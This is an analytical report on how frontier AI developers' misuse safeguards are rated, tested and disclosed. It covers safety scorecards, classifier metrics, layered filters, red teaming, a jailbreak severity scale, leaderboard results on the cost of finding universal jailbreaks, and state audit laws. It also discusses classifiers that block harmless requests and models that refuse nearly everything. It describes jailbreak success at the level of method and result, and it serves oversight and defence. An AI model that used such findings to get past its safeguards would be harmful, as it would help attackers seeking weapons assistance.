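Stelling and colleagues score Meta narrowly above Google DeepMind, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, also rates Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in what each group graded. They graded only the companies' frameworks, where Meta makes more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after release. The other groups also counted things such as safety research and the reports that companies publish with their models.

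The institute's AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators in six areas, and its summaries can include what a company did as well as what it promised. The Google DeepMind entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) describes the company's process for approving a model and then how Gemini 2.5 Pro fared. The model did not reach the critical level for helping with cyber attacks, but it did set off an earlier alert, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up its safeguards. Readers can judge a threshold much better when they know what the company did as a model approached it.

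### Other ways to sort safeguards

The Forum's five categories cover less than the taxonomy in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The researchers collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and research groups. They tried several ways of sorting them, including by stage of risk management, by the people responsible and by the risk each one addresses. The scheme that fit best combined the stages of an AI system's life with a distinction between technical and human measures. After three rounds of revision, they had four categories and 23 subcategories, which fit all but 16 of the mitigations.

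| Category | Share of the 831 mitigations |
|---|---|
| Operational processes, such as testing and monitoring | 36% |
| Governance and oversight | 30% |
| Transparency and accountability | 21% |
| Technical and security measures | 12% |

By a rough count, seven of the 23 subcategories cover the same topics as the Forum's first four categories. Those seven contain 207 mitigations, about a quarter of the total. Much of the rest concerns boards, whistleblowers, audits and disclosure, which the Forum deliberately left out or covers elsewhere. The subcategory for model and infrastructure security appears in 11 of the 13 documents, more than any other technical subcategory.

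A wider scheme makes it easier to see what a company has left out, but it has overlaps too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that testing overlaps with risk management, and they found that writers use "red teaming" for quite different activities. They did not assess how well any of the mitigations work. None of their 13 documents is a company's framework, so the shares reflect people's proposals and are weak evidence of what developers have promised.

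*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts mitigations by where developers apply them: to the data, the model, the surrounding system or the wider ecosystem. This separates data filtering, which happens before training, from unlearning, which happens after it. The Forum groups both under capability limitation. The system level would include both monitoring and access control, so it would no longer matter which of the two a trusted-access programme resembles more, but this broader group would give less detail. The Forum's biology brief and cyber report both offer a similar scheme, with model, system and societal levels, but arrange their tables by the original five categories.

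### Does one standard suit every model?

The Forum has a reasonable defence against demands for stricter comparison. It writes in its biology brief that the right safeguards may depend on the model and on how the developer releases it. Refusal training, for example, may hold up less well in an open-weight model. The Forum repeats the point in its cyber report, and it doesn't recommend an ideal combination of safeguards in either document.

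This is a good argument against comparing companies by counting their techniques. Monitoring can't cover downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and a specialised model with no dangerous abilities may not need much monitoring, so two companies can list different techniques and be equally careful.

Differences between companies are a weaker argument against stating goals than against prescribing safeguards. For any release, a developer could require that a determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice. One company might meet that standard with classifiers and identity checks. Another, planning an open-weight release, might have to rely on filtered training data, and keep the weights private if filtering wasn't enough. Forum members could choose their own safeguards and still publish the level of resistance they require for each dangerous ability, when the requirement applies, and how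 their safeguards performed in tests.

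## Can outsiders check that the safeguards work?

Outsiders can partly check whether the safeguards work. Anyone with an account can attack a public model and count how often the attacks succeed, and several groups now do this systematically and publish the results. But most of the evidence a company used to decide that its safeguards were good enough stays inside the company. *Frontier Mitigations* describes how developers gather that evidence, but it doesn't set a passing score for the tests or require developers to publish the results.

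### Testing one safeguard

Developers can test a classifier in isolation by measuring its recall, the share of harmful requests it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Raising one usually lowers the other, because a classifier strict enough to catch nearly all harmful requests will also block many innocent users.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier flags 90 of the harmful ones and 1,000 of the harmless ones. The classifier catches 90 per cent of harmful requests (its recall), but only about 8 per cent of the requests it flags are harmful (its precision). The company could truthfully report 99.9 per cent accuracy, even though a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.99 per cent.

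Even the developer has trouble measuring recall, because that requires knowing which harmful requests the classifier missed. In practice, developers write a set of test requests, and the measured recall depends on how hard those are to detect. A recall of 95 per cent on plainly worded requests is poor evidence that the classifier catches disguised ones. The Forum suggests using AI models to write more varied test cases, which should help to find gaps, but an outsider who sees only the final percentage can't tell whether the developer did this.

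### Testing safeguards together

Outsiders also can't calculate how well the whole system works from percentages for single safeguards alone. Suppose a company reveals only that it runs two filters, and that each misses 10 per cent of harmful requests. The share that gets through depends on whether both filters miss the same requests, as in the earlier example of refusal training and a classifier, and on how the company has connected them.

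| Arrangement | Failures independent | Same requests fool both |
|---|---|---|
| Both filters check every request, and either can block it | 1% get through | 10% get through |
| The second filter checks only what the first one flags | 19% get through | 10% get through |

The arrangement in the bottom row saves computing power, and Anthropic's two-stage system is a version of it. Anything the first filter misses never reaches the second, so a developer has to make the first one very sensitive. An outsider who knows only that both filters exist can't tell which of these cases holds, and the worst figure is 19 times the best. The share of harmful requests that got past the complete system when both filters were tested together would settle the question.

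Even that number would be an average over the test requests, whereas attackers look for the wording that gets past every safeguard. Developers therefore also pay people to attack the combined system. The Frontier Model Forum lists several ways to do this. A company's own safety team knows how the model was built but may share its colleagues' blind spots. Specialist firms, known as external red teams, bring experience from other companies' models. Academics can get privileged access and publish their findings after a delay. In bug bounty programmes, the company pays anyone who reports a new jailbreak.

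Test results depend partly on how much access the testers had. According to the Forum, many developers give testers at least as much access as a real attacker would have, for example by raising the limit on how many requests they can send. This makes a good result more convincing. The choice of testers also matters. Outside experts broke a version of Anthropic's classifiers that had held up against paid testers. A company's statement that its testers found nothing is therefore weak evidence unless the company also says who they were, how long they tried and what access they had.

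### From test results to residual risk

A developer still has to judge from these results how much risk remains. The Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to build models for this. The models combine data on the effort needed to get past the safeguards with experts' estimates of how many attackers there are and how long they would persist.

Expert estimates can easily affect the conclusion more than test results do. Suppose 100 people a year would try to misuse a model for a biological attack, and red teams need about 40 hours to get past its safeguards. If experts expect five of the 100 to persist that long, the safeguards are estimated to stop 95 per cent of them. If they expect 20 to persist, the estimated residual risk is four times as high, even though the test results are the same. Developers can vary one input at a time, a method called sensitivity analysis,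 to find out which assumptions affect the result most. An outsider would need to see those assumptions to judge the conclusion.

Safety cases, which developers have borrowed from other industries, could help outsiders check safeguards because they state an argument's assumptions as well as its evidence. The Forum's example from AI is Anthropic's published report on the safeguards for its Claude 4 model. In it, Anthropic explained how it designed the safeguards and why it considered the remaining risk low enough for release. It also listed the operating requirements it must keep meeting for the argument to hold.

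A document like this makes specific claims that critics can dispute. For instance, if an operating requirement is no longer met, the company can no longer rely on its own argument. But Anthropic wrote the argument and supplied the evidence, so a reader can check the reasoning far more easily than the facts. According to the Forum, only some developers had begun to explore such documents by mid-2025.

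*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research group FAR.AI, makes the more modest demand that companies report test results from both before and after they add safeguards. A model that gives no useful help with weapons may lack dangerous knowledge, or it may have a great deal and refuse to share it. Test results from after the safeguards were added can look identical in the two cases, but only the model with the knowledge becomes dangerous when someone finds a jailbreak.

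### Rating a jailbreak

Companies and governments have had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. This became an urgent problem for Anthropic in June 2026, when export controls briefly forced it to suspend its Claude Fable 5 model. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded that the industry needed a consistent approach to jailbreaks, and was working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

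In July, Anthropic published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It has four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a low or high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | High if the output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task it works on | Zero if it works on only one vulnerability |
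| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack | High if the model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Zero if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, full marks if it is public |

The four scores add up to a level between 0 (none) and 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets a 0 without further scoring. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

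Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available on the day of the assessment. It gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time, when nothing else could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner already detects the flaw. The lower rating is sensible for an old vulnerability, but the rating would also fall if a rival released an equally capable model without safeguards. This is the "risk creep" that the Forum associates with marginal standards.

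The Forum followed with its own proposal in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, which security teams have long used to score software vulnerabilities. The proposal grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy, which closely matches three of Anthropic's four axes. Anthropic and the three partners that Quartz names all belong to the Forum, so the Forum's version probably developed from the July draft. Both versions deal with cyber attacks, and neither would help anyone compare jailbreaks for biological weapons.

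A common scale for rating jailbreaks should make it harder for a company to dismiss a serious one as trivial, or for a government to overreact to a minor one. It is less useful for judging safeguards as a whole, because it rates jailbreaks one at a time, after somebody has found them, and a company that barely looks for them will have few to report.

Anthropic's July post also includes a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block, which may be more useful to outside testers. For example, Fable 5's classifiers should always block work on ransomware but allow debugging and the analysis of security logs. With the list, a tester can tell whether a classifier is failing or following policy. However, Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests it considers harmless or nearly so, as a safety margin, so it has chosen to accept some wrongly blocked requests.

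### Attacking the models from outside

FAR.AI has tried to measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak, which severity ratings leave out. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it ran the same automated attacks on four leading models under the same conditions, using several hundred thousand prompts in total. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cyber attacks. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find one.

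FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 at a cost of less than $300 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one the same way would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI's results are the best evidence so far that safeguards in the same category can differ greatly in strength. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all belong to the Forum, and their frameworks all mention refusal training and automated monitoring. But by FAR.AI's method, an attacker would have had to spend at least 45 times as much attacking Anthropic's or OpenAI's model as attacking Google's.

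The dollar figures only represent a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools. For some models, expert testers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, and FAR.AI also held some attacks back. Even $14,000 would not deter a well-funded group. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety. His objection is fair, and FAR.AI expresses similar reservations about its method. But an incomplete test can still reveal a weakness, so the results are much better evidence against the models that failed than in favour of those that held.

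Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any frontier model should withstand. It based the standard entirely on defences that at least some developers already use, so a company that falls short can't easily claim that the technology doesn't exist. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. *Frontier Mitigations* sets no comparable minimum.

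All four models now have successors. The security company Gray Swan publishes newer figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In reports from November 2026, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, Gemini's figure was 6.2 per cent.

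Attackers can try more than once, so these low rates understate their chance of eventually succeeding. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts on the Gemini model and in 50 on the OpenAI one. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company that watches for repeated attacks might close the account well before the fiftieth attempt. Success on one request is also much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak. These figures therefore show that a gap remains in Gray Swan's tests, but not whether Google has closed the one FAR.AI found.

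A model could do well on any of these tests by refusing nearly everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. The index combines four public tests with a new one that applies common jailbreak techniques.

A more basic limit is that sending prompts and reading the answers only shows outside testers how the public product behaves at the time of the test. They would need access inside the company to learn how human reviewers handle flagged accounts, how carefully the company checks the identities of trusted users, and how much misuse its monitoring misses in real traffic.

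### Who can demand disclosure or an audit

A third-party assessment is an examination by a body outside the developer. Companies usually arrange these assessments voluntarily, choose the assessor and decide what the assessor may see. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits, but finds that companies' frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits" and numerical thresholds.

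Three US states have begun to turn some of this into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer is following its framework, which gives published commitments some legal force. It also protects whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to reveal that a company has quietly dropped a safeguard. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report a critical incident within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

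Unlike those two laws, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

How much the public learns will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor could confirm that a company runs every classifier its framework mentions without measuring how many harmful requests get past them. The Future of Life Institute found that some frameworks contain no numerical thresholds, which leaves an auditor little to measure against. A vague framework may be the easiest to comply with, which gives companies a reason to keep theirs vague.

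The industry may also end up choosing its own auditors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a standards authority that would reportedly certify auditors, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies intend to set it up without government oversight. Accountants and brokers have worked under similar arrangements, but usually with a public regulator overseeing them.

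The federal government has been less open than the states. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models' capabilities but decided not to release it publicly. Outsiders therefore can't use it to hold developers accountable.

### How much to publish

Developers have a good reason for secrecy. Readers could use a full description of a working jailbreak to carry it out, and a developer may need weeks to fix the weakness. Anthropic's severity scale reflects this risk by scoring a jailbreak higher for discoverability once it is public. Gray Swan, an outside tester, also keeps its test questions private, mainly so that developers don't end up training on them.

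The Forum has its members share such details with each other. Its *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that the member firms signed in March 2025, which covers jailbreaks and other ways past a model's safeguards. This helps members fix weaknesses without revealing them to attackers, but the public doesn't learn how many there were or how long the fixes took.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that independent researchers who discover jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them to AI companies, although the companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds jailbreaks professionally, so he has an interest in better treatment for such researchers. Still, ordinary software companies have had established procedures for handling reports of security flaws for decades.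 Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

Secrecy is much harder to justify for overall results. Attackers gain little from learning that a system stopped 99 per cent of harmful requests in a joint test, or that a red team spent 1,000 hours testing it. The best objection to public rankings is that they might direct attackers to the weakest model. But if attackers can find that model themselves for less than $300, hiding the ranking mostly keeps the information from customers and regulators.

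Some of the evidence that outsiders may most need to judge the system would also help attackers if published, such as the exact score at which a classifier blocks an answer or the topics on which it performs worst. An independent assessor could examine this evidence in confidence and publish only a conclusion. Readers would then have to trust the assessor instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the company can't choose a lenient assessor.
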